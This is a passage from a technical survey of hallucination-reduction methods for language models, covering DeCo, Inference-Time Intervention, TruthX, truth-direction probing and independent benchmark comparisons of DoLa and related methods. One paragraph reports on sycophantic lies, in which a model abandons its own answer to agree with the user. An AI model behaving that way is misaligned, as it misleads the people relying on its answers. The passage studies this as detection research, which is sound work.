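Wang and colleagues first trained a probe at each layer of a 7B model to tell whether an object named in a caption is really in the picture. They used 1,200 balanced pairs of examples and tested the probes on captions from a different set of images. The best probe was right about 80% of the time, even though the model had named many objects that were not there. Accuracy was higher at earlier layers than at the end. This shows that the hidden states contain the information, but it does not show that an earlier layer's prediction ranked the right object first.

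In their second experiment, they had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs, found every object it mentioned that was not in the picture, and fed the model the text up to that word. They kept the cases in which at least one real object was among the final candidates, and read each layer's prediction with the model's output head. Real objects were more probable than the hallucinated one by a set margin mainly between layers 20 and 28. In one example, the correct words "umbrella" and "blue" became probable from layer 18, but their probabilities dropped sharply from about layer 30 and ended below those of "bird" and "green".

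When Wang and colleagues removed the picture, 91% of the hallucinated tokens were still among the model's top candidates. They conclude that the errors come from the language model's prior over which words appear in such a sentence. That is plausible, but we would need the same figure for objects that are in the picture to tell whether hallucinated objects depend less on it.

In all the cases tested, the final layer had picked a wrong object. The decoding rule identified a real object in 62% of them by choosing the candidate with the highest probability between layers 20 and 28, and in 71% when the range began at layer 15. This is direct evidence for late suppression, but it does not carry over directly to factual questions. Many different objects can correctly continue a caption, so some correct token is more likely to lead at an earlier layer than when "Olympia" is the only correct answer.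 The sample also excludes cases in which no real object was a serious candidate at the final layer.

### DeCo's results

Wang and colleagues tested four models with language components of 7 billion parameters. The table shows results for greedy decoding, DoLa and DeCo, in that order. The first column of scores is the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the picture, so lower is better. The second is the F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, on POPE, a test of whether models can tell if particular objects are present.

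| Model | Captions with a false object | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 / 48.4 / 41.2 | 80.0 / 83.4 / 84.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 / 32.2 / 27.0 | 58.5 / 72.8 / 77.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 / 47.8 / 37.8 | 82.2 / 83.2 / 86.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 46.0 / 46.8 / 42.2 | 85.2 / 85.8 / 86.3 |

On captioning, DeCo does better than greedy decoding for all four models, and DoLa does slightly worse than greedy decoding for three of them, as expected if late suppression occurs. On POPE, however, both methods improve on greedy decoding for all four models, even though DeCo adds earlier layers' logits and DoLa subtracts them. At least one method's gains on POPE must therefore have a cause other than the premise behind that method.

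Tests of the layer range give better support for DeCo's premise. Using layers 20 to 28 clearly reduced false objects, while layers 1 to 16 had almost no effect and layers 29 to 32 had very little. When Wang and colleagues randomly shifted the chosen layer by up to five places, the share of captions with a false object rose from 39.3% to 45.6% for InstructBLIP and from 38.8% to 42.2% for LLaVA-1.5. The other two models did worse by 0.9 and 2.5 points. So the choice of layer matters more for DeCo than it seems to for SLED.

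Some of the improvement comes with a loss of detail. On a second set of about 1,000 images, DeCo reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned a false object from 34.3% to 28.1%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 48.9% to 47.5%. Larger values of $\alpha$ reduced false objects further but could make the text repetitive. DeCo took about 1.2 times as long as ordinary decoding.

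Wang and colleagues note that DoLa rests on a different assumption, that information from the shallow layers interferes with factual recall. They also suggest that text-only models may hallucinate in a similar way, but the only evidence they cite is that probes often detect false statements best in the middle layers of those models too. The closest text-only counterpart to DeCo is to stop at an earlier layer, as Halawi and colleagues did for prompts with misleading examples. Unlike DeCo, stopping early discards whatever the remaining layers add, including any facts the model recalls only in those layers.

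## Shifting activations along a truth direction

DoLa, SLED and DeCo leave a model's hidden states alone and change only the scores from which it picks the next token. Inference-Time Intervention, or ITI, changes the states themselves. While the model writes, ITI adds a fixed vector to the outputs of a few dozen attention heads, and the remaining layers continue from the altered state. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, proposed the method after finding that probes could tell true answers from false ones far more often than the model gave true answers itself. (This is a different group from the one behind contrastive decoding.)

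### The gap between probes and answers

An attention block consists of several heads, each of which computes attention separately and adds its own vector to the hidden state. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. Li and colleagues turned the questions of TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, and trained a separate linear probe on each head's output at the last token of the pair.

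Many probes did no better than chance. The best one, for a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time, and the most accurate probes were mainly for heads in the early and middle layers. Li and colleagues report a gap of 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and the accuracy of LLaMA-7B's own answers. They take this as a sign that information in the intermediate layers doesn't reach the output.

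However, the two figures measure different abilities. The probe classifies finished answers written by people, and guessing would be right about half the time. The model has to produce its own answers, to questions that Lin and colleagues wrote to provoke mistakes. The probe may also score well partly by detecting how true answers in this dataset tend to be worded, since TurnTrout's decision tree did well without access to the questions.

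### How the method works

ITI has a preparation stage (steps 1 to 4), which requires labelled answers, and a generation stage (step 5):

1. The program runs the model on each labelled pair and records every head's output at the last token.
2. It trains one probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and ranks the heads by the probes' accuracy on the rest.
3. It keeps the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes.
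4. For each of these heads, it subtracts the average output for false answers from the average output for true ones. This difference, scaled to length one, is the direction $\theta$. The program also measures $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along $\theta$.
5. At every generated token, it adds $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the output of each chosen head.

If $a_\ell^j$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ and $Q_\ell^j$ is the matrix that converts it to the size of the hidden state, the attention step becomes

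$$u_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_j Q_\ell^j\left(a_\ell^j + \alpha\,\sigma_\ell^j\,\theta_\ell^j\right)$$

with $\theta = 0$ for all other heads. Li and colleagues had no theory to suggest good values for $K$ and $\alpha$. They tried a range of both, using 5% of the questions for training and 5% for validation, 81 questions in all, and settled on $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$ after weighing several scores. For most of the main tests they found the heads and directions on one half of the questions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

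An $\alpha$ of 15 moves a head's output by 15 standard deviations, far outside its usual range. If the standard deviation along $\theta$ is about 0.2, the method adds about 3. But a comparison on LLaMA-7B shows that the direction of the shift matters more than its size. The comparison uses the best $\alpha$ for each direction and a combined score for truthful and informative answers.

| Direction | $\alpha$ | Combined score |
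|---|---|---|
| No shift | – | 30.5 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 |
| Found without true/false labels | 5 | 33.4 |
| Weights of the probe | 15 | 34.8 |
| Difference between the averages | 20 | 42.3 |

A large random shift had almost no effect. Shifting along the probe's own weights, which are chosen to separate true from false, gained only about a third as much as shifting along the difference between the averages. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. The difference between the averages also includes everything else that distinguishes true answers from false ones in the training data, such as a more cautious tone, which could explain part of its advantage.

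The added vector is the same for every question and token, so a developer can store it in the model's bias terms, the constants that each layer already adds. Generation then takes almost no extra compute.

ITI needs labelled answers to find its directions, while layer contrast needs labelled data at most to choose a group of layers. ITI also acts much earlier in the computation. DoLa can only re-rank tokens that already have a high probability at the final layer. An ITI shift in layer 14 passes through 18 more layers, which may amplify it, leave the output unchanged or retrieve new information as a result. The shift can therefore raise the probability of a token that would otherwise have been very unlikely.

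### Results on TruthfulQA

The main results are below, in percentages. The combined score is the product of the truthful and informative scores, so the last column gives an approximate informative score, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truthful score. The LLaMA rows use 5% of the questions as labelled data, while the rows for Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, use half at a time.

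| Model and method | Combined | Truthful | Multiple choice | Informative (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 97 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the labelled questions | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 | 77 |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 | 89 |
| LLaMA-7B, labelled questions in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 | 100 |
| The same, with ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 | 96 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 27.8 | 99 |
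| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 31.9 | 98 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 93 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 38.9 | 84 |

The most impressive result is for Alpaca, whose truthfulness doubled while its answers remained almost as informative, so refusals can explain very little of the gain. Showing LLaMA-7B the labelled questions as worked examples did better than ITI on every measure. Adding ITI to these examples raised the combined score by two more points but did not improve multiple-choice results.

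The multiple-choice gains are all small, from 0.2 to 5.6 points. SLED and END also had large gains on written answers and small gains when the model only ranked fixed answers.

ITI also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Vicuna's average loss per token rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so the typical probability of the actual next token roughly halved. LLaMA-7B's loss rose from 2.16 to 2.48. Restricting the shift to selected heads limits this damage. When Li and colleagues selected individual components of the heads' outputs instead of whole heads, truthfulness on LLaMA-7B rose to 55.3%, but the loss reached 4.01 and the combined score was lower than with whole heads.

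### Caution and the strength of the shift

As $\alpha$ grows, the model answers more truthfully but also replies "I have no comment" to more questions. The combined score therefore rises and then falls. Li and colleagues recommend a high $\alpha$ for users who mainly want to avoid falsehoods and a lower one for those who also want helpful answers.

The standard prompt suggests this reply and also instructs the model to beware of common myths and to answer only when completely certain. A vector that made the model follow these instructions more closely could raise truthfulness without correcting any fact.

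The answers that Li and colleagues published show several kinds of change. The best evidence for the method comes from changes that required specific knowledge. For example, when asked which cities get more snow than Montreal, the model first claimed that no city in Canada does, but with the shift it named Buffalo, Syracuse and Burlington.

On the nine opinion questions, five answers changed from false to true. Four of the new answers denied that there was a single answer or best option, and the fifth was "I have no comment". Many true answers in TruthfulQA deny the premise of the question in this way, so a model with a general tendency towards denial would score well.

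Some of the supposed corrections are doubtful. When asked what happens if you step on the cracks in the pavement, the model originally answered that you will break your mother's back. The answer after the shift, that you may break your leg, counts as true. So does "Winters in London and New York are similar", although the reference answer is that New York is colder and has more snow. When asked which cities get more rain than Seattle, the model originally named New York and Miami. After the shift, it gave only Seattle's annual rainfall, which also counts as a change from false to true.

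### Other question sets

Li and colleagues applied the directions they had found on TruthfulQA to three other benchmarks without further tuning. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the model only had to give the true answer a higher probability than one false answer written by GPT-4. These two results don't show whether ITI helps a model recall an answer unaided, and the TriviaQA scores aren't comparable with those from tests where models write their own answers.

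*TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) reran ITI on a later model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, alongside its own method, and the results were less favourable to ITI. It used the publicly available ITI model and outputs. All scores are percentages, and those below the first four rows are for choosing among given answers.

| Measure | No shift | ITI | TruthX |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 37.0 | 41.7 | 73.0 |
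| TruthfulQA, informative | 86.3 | 77.7 | 89.7 |
| TruthfulQA, combined | 31.9 | 32.4 | 65.5 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 54.2 |
| Natural Questions | 54.9 | 57.8 | 59.6 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 | 66.0 | 66.8 |
| FACTOR, news | 64.7 | 53.3 | 65.8 |
| FACTOR, expert | 64.8 | 51.7 | 65.3 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 57.0 | 43.8 | 57.2 |

ITI barely changed the combined score and left MC1 unchanged. The model replied "I have no comment" to 187 of the 817 questions. If the judge rated all these replies as truthful, they make up more than half of its 341 truthful answers. On FACTOR, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points. Zhang and colleagues were comparing ITI with their own method and had little reason to tune it, but the drop on FACTOR is too large to dismiss for that reason.

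### TruthX

ITI shifts a head's output directly, which can also disturb other information in that output. TruthX first tries to isolate truthfulness by training a small network to convert the output of an attention or feed-forward block into two codes, one for meaning and one for truthfulness, and to rebuild the output from both. It trains the network on pairs of true and false answers to the same question, using only tokens that occur in both answers so that their meaning differs as little as possible.

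The editing direction $\delta$ runs from the average truthfulness code of false answers to that of true ones. If $s$ and $t$ are the codes for meaning and truthfulness and Dec rebuilds an output from them, TruthX changes an output $x$ to

$$\hat x = x + \alpha\left[\mathrm{Dec}(s,\, t+\delta) - \mathrm{Dec}(s,\, t-\delta)\right]$$

A 32-layer model has 64 blocks, and the method shifts activations in the ten where the truthfulness code best separates true from false answers. Across 13 models, most with about 7 billion parameters, the combined score rose by an average of 20 points and MC1 by an average of 15.

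Unlike ITI's gains, TruthX's gains on TruthfulQA extend to the multiple-choice format. Refusals explain little of them, since Llama-2-7B-Chat with TruthX declined to comment on only 87 questions. But the same edit barely raised scores on TriviaQA and added at most 1.2 points on FACTOR, whereas a general improvement in truthfulness should have carried over better. TruthX is trained on TruthfulQA answers, though not on answers to the questions it is tested on, so it may have partly learned what a true answer to this kind of question looks like.

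The learned edit also works only within a model family. An edit trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat raised MC1 from 31.8% to 48.4% for the base model and from 36.1% to 49.6% for Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which also descends from Llama 2. The same edit lowered MC1 from 52.3% to 24.9% for a Mistral chat model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely determines the direction and that later fine-tuning changes it little.

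### How general truth directions are

A direction that represents truth in general should separate true from false statements on any topic and in any wording. Researchers test this by training a probe on one set of statements and applying it to another. They usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC near 0 means the probe almost always scores the false statement higher.

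Negation is a simple test of a truth probe. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" should also work on ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B and its chat version, but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

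The choice of layer may account for some of the failures. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe for simple statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On the negated statements, the same probe had an AUROC near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and worked only from the middle layers on. The probes in the early layers had learned a pattern that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Even nearly perfect accuracy on one kind of statement is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth.

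Probes also generalized poorly to harder statements. Those trained on two-city statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present but along a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on equations with one operation did much worse on equations with two, and worse still on equations with three. Poulis and colleagues caution that the harder statements were also longer.

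The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement, the truth direction in the early and middle layers was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. This could be a problem for ITI, which finds its directions on bare question-answer pairs but applies them after a prompt full of instructions. However, Poulis and colleagues studied whole hidden states rather than single heads, and they didn't examine what the models write.

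General directions seem to exist alongside the narrow ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on statements true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction and in ethics. Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. They almost completely failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. But a probe trained on all the datasets worked on all of them. The probes that failed to transfer had therefore missed a shared direction that the model does have.

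Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on the factual and fictional types detected sycophantic lies less well after instruction tuning. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. This is compatible with TruthX transferring from a base model to its chat version, because TruthfulQA doesn't test sycophancy. Later training may move some truth directions but leave the one for common misconceptions in place.

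### What a successful shift implies

Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a model a picture of what is true in the real world, even when its output indicates otherwise. The experiments don't support the further conclusion that the correct answer had already formed and late layers overwrote it.

ITI adds the same vector for every question, so the vector can't contain the names of snowy cities. If the model names them correctly after the shift, that is good evidence that the knowledge was already in its weights, but it doesn't show when the answer forms. The evidence is weaker for later methods that compute a new correction each time. *TruthFlow* (2025), for example, trains a second model to produce a vector for each question, and that vector could contain part of the answer.

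Suppose that a shift in layer 14 changes the answer about Washington State's capital from "Seattle" to "Olympia". Under late suppression, "Olympia" would have led in the middle layers without the shift, and the shift stopped later layers from lowering its probability. Under late addition, "Olympia" would not have led in any layer, and the shift caused later layers to retrieve it or raise its probability. The shift may instead have made the model less likely to give the most popular answer, which was wrong in this case. The output is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart would require reading the layers' predictions without the shift to see whether "Olympia" ever led. Li and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism.

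Subtracting TruthX's direction instead of adding it lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 from 34.6% to 15.5%. When asked whom you would meet at 123 Sesame Street, the model then answered "Elmo and his pet dragon, Mr. Snuffles". The shift led the model to compose a new false answer, not to reveal an original one that late layers normally suppress. Adding the direction could likewise lead the model to compose a new true answer rather than reveal a suppressed one.

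Ying and colleagues measured more directly how a shift changes the probabilities of right and wrong answers. They took about 1,000 factual questions, paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and added truth directions at layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of the domain-specific directions helped slightly. On average, they raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by about 7%, although it was better at detecting falsehoods across domains.

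The gain was largest, about 10%, where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one. The helpful directions lowered the wrong answer's probability and left the correct answer's unchanged. If the shifts had released a suppressed correct answer, its probability should have risen, especially on questions the model was getting wrong. The test may understate what steering can do, because Ying and colleagues took the wrong answers from other questions. Few of them would have been as plausible as "Seattle", and the model favoured the wrong answer in fewer than about a tenth of the pairs.

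## Independent comparisons on newer models and other tasks

Most of the gains described so far come from researchers testing their own methods, usually on a base model or an early chat model. In June 2026 Sun, an independent researcher, published a more direct test on later models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DoLa, contrastive decoding and ITI all scored slightly below greedy decoding on TruthfulQA. That comparison used only 100 questions, so it can rule out a large gain but not a modest one. Other groups have compared DoLa with greedy decoding on summarisation, translation, mathematics and code, with mixed results. They also found side effects that TruthfulQA doesn't measure.

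### Six controls

Sun designed six controls, each against a different way of getting a misleading result:

| Possible error | Control |
|---|---|
| Training data overlaps with the test questions | Train on 512 examples from HaluEval QA, a different benchmark |
| The judge is biased | Use two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-235B, and three grading prompts |
| A free change of settings would work as well | Try a range of temperatures and of cut-offs for nucleus sampling |
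| Answers change in length or refusals become rarer | Score answers of similar length, and answers that aren't refusals, separately |
| The difference is due to the choice of questions | Calculate 95% confidence intervals by resampling the questions 10,000 times |
| The difference is due to random variation between runs | Repeat the evaluation with three random seeds, which gave a spread of ±1.3 points |

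The study covers Llama-3-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, two other Llama models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Besides TruthfulQA, it uses 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from HaluEval QA, which tests for hallucination on factual questions. The 15 methods are two simple sampling settings, DoLa, contrastive decoding, ITI, three small trained adapters, and seven methods that make the model reason about its answer or revise it.

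These are the main results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 TruthfulQA questions, in percentages:

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66 | 69 | 59 |
| Temperature 0.3 | – | – | 61 |
| Nucleus sampling, cut-off 0.5 | – | – | 61 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65 | 67 | 58 |
| Contrastive decoding | 93 | 61 | 57 |
| ITI, best of three strengths | 68 | 65 | 56 |
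| TRACE-LD, an adapter that adjusts the logits | 68 | 72 | 60 |
| HiddenSteer, another adapter | 58 | 60 | 53 |
| LoRA, a third adapter | 59 | 57 | 49 |
| Self-critique, in which the model revises its answer | 75 | 83 | 71 |

The seven DoLa settings included early, middle and late groups of candidate layers and three fixed layers. Elsewhere in the paper, Sun reports combined scores of 58 to 60% for these settings and about 61% for greedy decoding. These figures probably come from the larger sample of 200 questions, because the higher baseline matches Sun's results on that sample. DoLa is one to three points behind greedy decoding in both cases.

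Sun had to reimplement DoLa because the official code can't run Llama 3. Sun also reimplemented ITI, using strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5. Li and colleagues originally used 15, so if both implementations scale strength the same way, Sun's strongest shift was a third as large.

With a weight of 0.1 on the weak model's prediction, contrastive decoding had a combined score of 66%, well above greedy decoding's, and its answers were both more truthful (84%) and more informative (76%). This doesn't fit Sun's conclusion that no earlier method beat a temperature of 0.3. The combined score fell to 40% as the weight rose to 2, which Sun presents as evidence that the method makes answers more cautious rather than more accurate. Sun doesn't discuss the improvement at 0.1. It could be chance, but a mild contrast may have helped.

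### What 100 questions can show

DoLa's deficit in the main table amounts to one question. The full benchmark gives an idea of how much such a difference could vary by chance:

| Method, all 817 questions | Truthful and informative | Difference from greedy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61.1 | – | – |
| Temperature 0.3 | 62.1 | +1.0 | −1.6 to +3.5 |
| TRACE-LD | 59.1 | −2.0 | −4.9 to +1.1 |
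| Self-critique | 64.1 | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 |

TRACE-LD did better than greedy decoding on 72 questions and worse on 88, so their results differed on about a fifth of the benchmark. If DoLa's results differ from greedy decoding's that often, the 95% interval for its effect on 100 questions is roughly −10 to +8 points. A gain of 12 to 17 points, which Chuang and colleagues reported for written answers from base LLaMA models, is unlikely on this model, but a gain of 5 points is plausible.

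Results on the 100-question sample are unstable. Self-critique gained 12 points on that sample but only 3.1 on all 817 questions, and TRACE-LD went from one point ahead of greedy decoding to two points behind.

The full-benchmark table doesn't include DoLa, contrastive decoding or ITI. Sun's headline claim is that no token-level method significantly improves the full benchmark, but apart from the change of temperature, this rests on TRACE-LD alone. Even with 817 questions, Sun calculates, the test would reliably detect only effects of about 4.8 points or more. (The paper's discussion gives the same limit for 200 questions, where it should be about twice as high.)

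Sun also examined why TRACE-LD failed. It changed 15% of the tokens, more than half of them function words, about equally often at the beginning, middle and end of answers. Sun tried 43 versions of the adapter, and their combined scores all fell within four points of each other. These results suggest that the adapter disturbed the text in general rather than correcting facts. The same may not be true of DoLa, which calculates its adjustments from an earlier layer instead of learning them from examples, as TRACE-LD does.

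### Judges, training data and refusals

The choice of judge affected the scores far more than most of the methods did. The table shows how the verdict on greedy decoding and TRACE-LD changed with the judge and its instructions:

| Judge | Greedy | TRACE-LD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, default prompt | 59 | 60 | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompt with a detailed rubric | 83 | 80 | −3 |
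| Qwen-235B | 70 | 49 | −21 |

Rewording the prompt raised the greedy score by 24 points, although the paper's text mentions only a 7-point effect. TRACE-LD also looks roughly harmless under one judge and very harmful under the other. Sun doesn't give such a breakdown for DoLa, contrastive decoding or ITI. Their scores appear to come from Llama-3.3-70B with the default prompt, because the main table has the same greedy score of 59%. A different judge could easily reverse a difference of one to three points.

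The evidence on training data is harder to interpret. Sun reports that an adapter gained 7.5 points when 27% of TruthfulQA's questions were in its training data, but only one point when it was trained on HaluEval. In a second experiment, however, the adapter did worse as the overlap increased:

| Training data | Share of TruthfulQA in the training data | Change from greedy |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, 512 examples | 0% | +1.5 |
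| Similar questions from outside the test set, 100 examples | 0% | +1.0 |
| TruthfulQA, 40 examples | 5% | 0 |
| TruthfulQA, 220 examples | 27% | −1.5 |

If the adapter were memorising test answers, more overlap should have raised its score. Sun still describes the second experiment as consistent with contamination, and doesn't explain why the same overlap produced +7.5 in one case and −1.5 in the other. Overlap can inflate a score, but these figures aren't enough to tell by how much. Overlap also matters less for DoLa than for ITI and TruthX, which learn their directions from TruthfulQA answers.

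Refusals and answer length had smaller effects. TRACE-LD's one-point advantage halved when Sun compared only answers of similar length, and excluding refusals turned it into a 2.2-point loss. All of these differences could be due to chance.

### Letting the model reason first

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason before it answers, did much better than any of the decoding methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

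| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval QA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Greedy | 61.1 | 36.6 | 75.6 |
| | Chain of thought | 73.0 | 56.0 | 81.2 |
| | Self-critique | 64.1 | 37.0 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Greedy | 76.1 | 39.0 | 62.8 |
| | Chain of thought | 75.5 | 68.5 | 78.8 |
| | Self-critique | 82.0 | 69.5 | 63.7 |

The gains on Llama are 5.6 points on TriviaQA, 12 on TruthfulQA and 19.4 on HaluEval. Unlike DoLa, chain of thought also works with models that are available only through an online service.

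The TruthfulQA gain from chain of thought is less certain than the other two. The 73.0% score matches a test on 200 questions, on which self-critique scored 73.5%. Self-critique dropped to 64.1% on the full benchmark. Sun doesn't report a full run for chain of thought, and its gain might shrink in the same way. On Qwen2.5, chain of thought didn't improve the TruthfulQA score.

Sun also checked whether the reasoning helped only because it made answers longer. When told to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences, the model scored 75%, and its answers averaged 245 characters, against 554 for greedy decoding, so greater length can't explain the gain. Brevity itself may have helped, since a shorter answer has fewer places for a false claim, and Sun doesn't report a version that asks for a short answer without reasoning. The gains on TriviaQA are easier to credit to reasoning, because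 those questions have short, definite answers.

### DoLa on other tasks

Shi and colleagues included DoLa in their comparison of fourteen decoding methods. They tried the lower and the upper half of the layers for each dataset and kept the better result, which favours DoLa slightly. The table shows scores for greedy decoding and then for DoLa with Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
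| GSM8K, maths problems | 13.9 → 15.4 | 24.8 → 22.1 |
| StrategyQA | 60.8 → 61.9 | 59.9 → 59.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 62.9 → 62.0 | 50.6 → 52.7 |
| HumanEval, programming | 12.8 → 15.2 | 12.8 → 15.9 |
| MBPP, programming | 17.8 → 18.4 | 17.2 → 18.0 |
| XSum, summaries | 27.2 → 25.9 | 16.4 → 8.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail, summaries | 23.4 → 22.6 | 22.6 → 16.9 |
| German to English | 28.8 → 25.5 | – |
| English to German | 22.6 → 19.8 | – |
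| FActScore, correct claims in biographies | – | 44.7 → 36.4 |
| AlpacaEval, preferred over a reference model | – | 76.4 → 55.4 |

DoLa's results on the base model were mixed, with small gains in programming and mathematics and losses in summarisation and translation, where the scores measure overlap with a reference text. On the chat model, DoLa did badly wherever the model had to write a longer text. Shi and colleagues also calculated each method's performance relative to the best method on each dataset, then averaged over all datasets. On the chat model, DoLa came last of the fourteen methods with 75%, and greedy decoding was next lowest with 88%.

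Shi and colleagues traced much of this to the chat model often failing to stop when it used DoLa. In one example, it completed a news article about a snooker player and offered to make changes, then repeatedly added fragments such as "To Complete the Text...". This can happen because the contrast may rank any continuation that passes the plausibility constraint above the token that ends the text. Unnecessary text lowers the overlap with a reference summary and may add false claims to a biography, so the loss of eight points on FActScore doesn't show that the model recalled facts less well.

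Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, also tested DoLa on summaries, but with the official code and Llama-2-13B-Chat. They used 175 articles from each dataset and two automatic measures of whether the article supports the summary. SummaC checks whether the summary's statements follow from the article, and QAFactEval compares answers to questions about both texts.

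| Dataset | Measure | Greedy | DoLa | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | SummaC | 0.447 | 0.436 | 0.474 |
| | QAFactEval | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.637 |
| XSum | SummaC | 0.356 | 0.339 | 0.386 |
| | QAFactEval | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.616 |

DoLa scores slightly below greedy decoding in every comparison, including on a second version of SummaC, but Malon and Zhu don't test whether the differences are statistically significant. Overlap with the reference summaries also hardly changes, so DoLa probably doesn't cause the same failure to stop generating here. That failure may depend on the implementation, the prompt or the model's size.

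There was little reason to expect DoLa to help with summarization, because a good summary needs facts from the article rather than from the model's memory. Beam search did better on all of these measures. So did Malon and Zhu's own method, which samples five versions of each sentence and keeps the one whose words recur most in the others. Its SummaC scores were 0.619 and 0.522.

The results in *Decoding Uncertainty* are more favourable to DoLa. They include two versions of Llama-3-8B at different stages of instruction tuning: one that had only learned from example answers, and one with further training on human preferences. The table again shows greedy decoding and then DoLa:

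| Task | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B, examples only | Llama-3-8B, with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11.4 → 11.6 | 53.0 → 55.7 | 5.8 → 5.9 |
| XSum | 15.1 → 17.9 | 20.6 → 21.1 | 16.9 → 17.3 |
| German to English | 17.4 → 17.3 | 40.2 → 41.3 | 31.2 → 35.0 |
| HumanEval | 34.8 → 36.6 | 48.2 → 49.4 | 39.6 → 33.5 |

(For the last model, the summarisation and translation scores seem to have changed places in the paper, and the table assumes that they have.)

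DoLa improved the Llama 3 model trained only on examples on all four tasks. Its 2.7-point gain on TriviaQA is unlikely to be due to chance, since the test had more than 17,000 questions. But the score measures word overlap with the reference answer, so extra words can lower it. The model trained on preferences scored below 6, probably because it wrote longer answers, since this training is unlikely to have erased nine tenths of its knowledge. DoLa's gain may therefore reflect more correct answers or just fewer unnecessary words.

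Results for longer factual texts also depend on the setup. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, used FActScore to test DoLa on Llama 2 chat models. DoLa lowered the score from 63.8% to 61.3% for the 7B model and raised it from 52.5% to 59.8% for the 13B model. But with DoLa, the 13B model responded to only 55.8% of the prompts, compared with 77.0% without it. Its higher score could partly result from answering fewer prompts, since declining to describe obscure people would leave the easier biographies.

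### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Some applications use a model's uncertainty to decide when to withhold an answer or pass it to a person. This works only if the model tends to be less certain when it is wrong. The prediction-rejection ratio measures how well uncertainty identifies bad answers. The evaluator discards answers, most uncertain first, tracks the quality of those that remain, and compares the result with that of discarding the worst answers first. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a negative score means the uncertainty is misleading.

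*Decoding Uncertainty* compares two simple measures of uncertainty: the probability of the whole answer, and the average entropy of the next-token predictions, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. The averages below cover question answering, translation and code, plus summarisation for four of the six models. The averages for Llama-2-7B-Chat are recalculated from its individual scores because the printed ones don't match them.

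| Model | Answer probability, greedy → DoLa | Token entropy, greedy → DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.6 → 23.4 | 18.9 → 14.7 |
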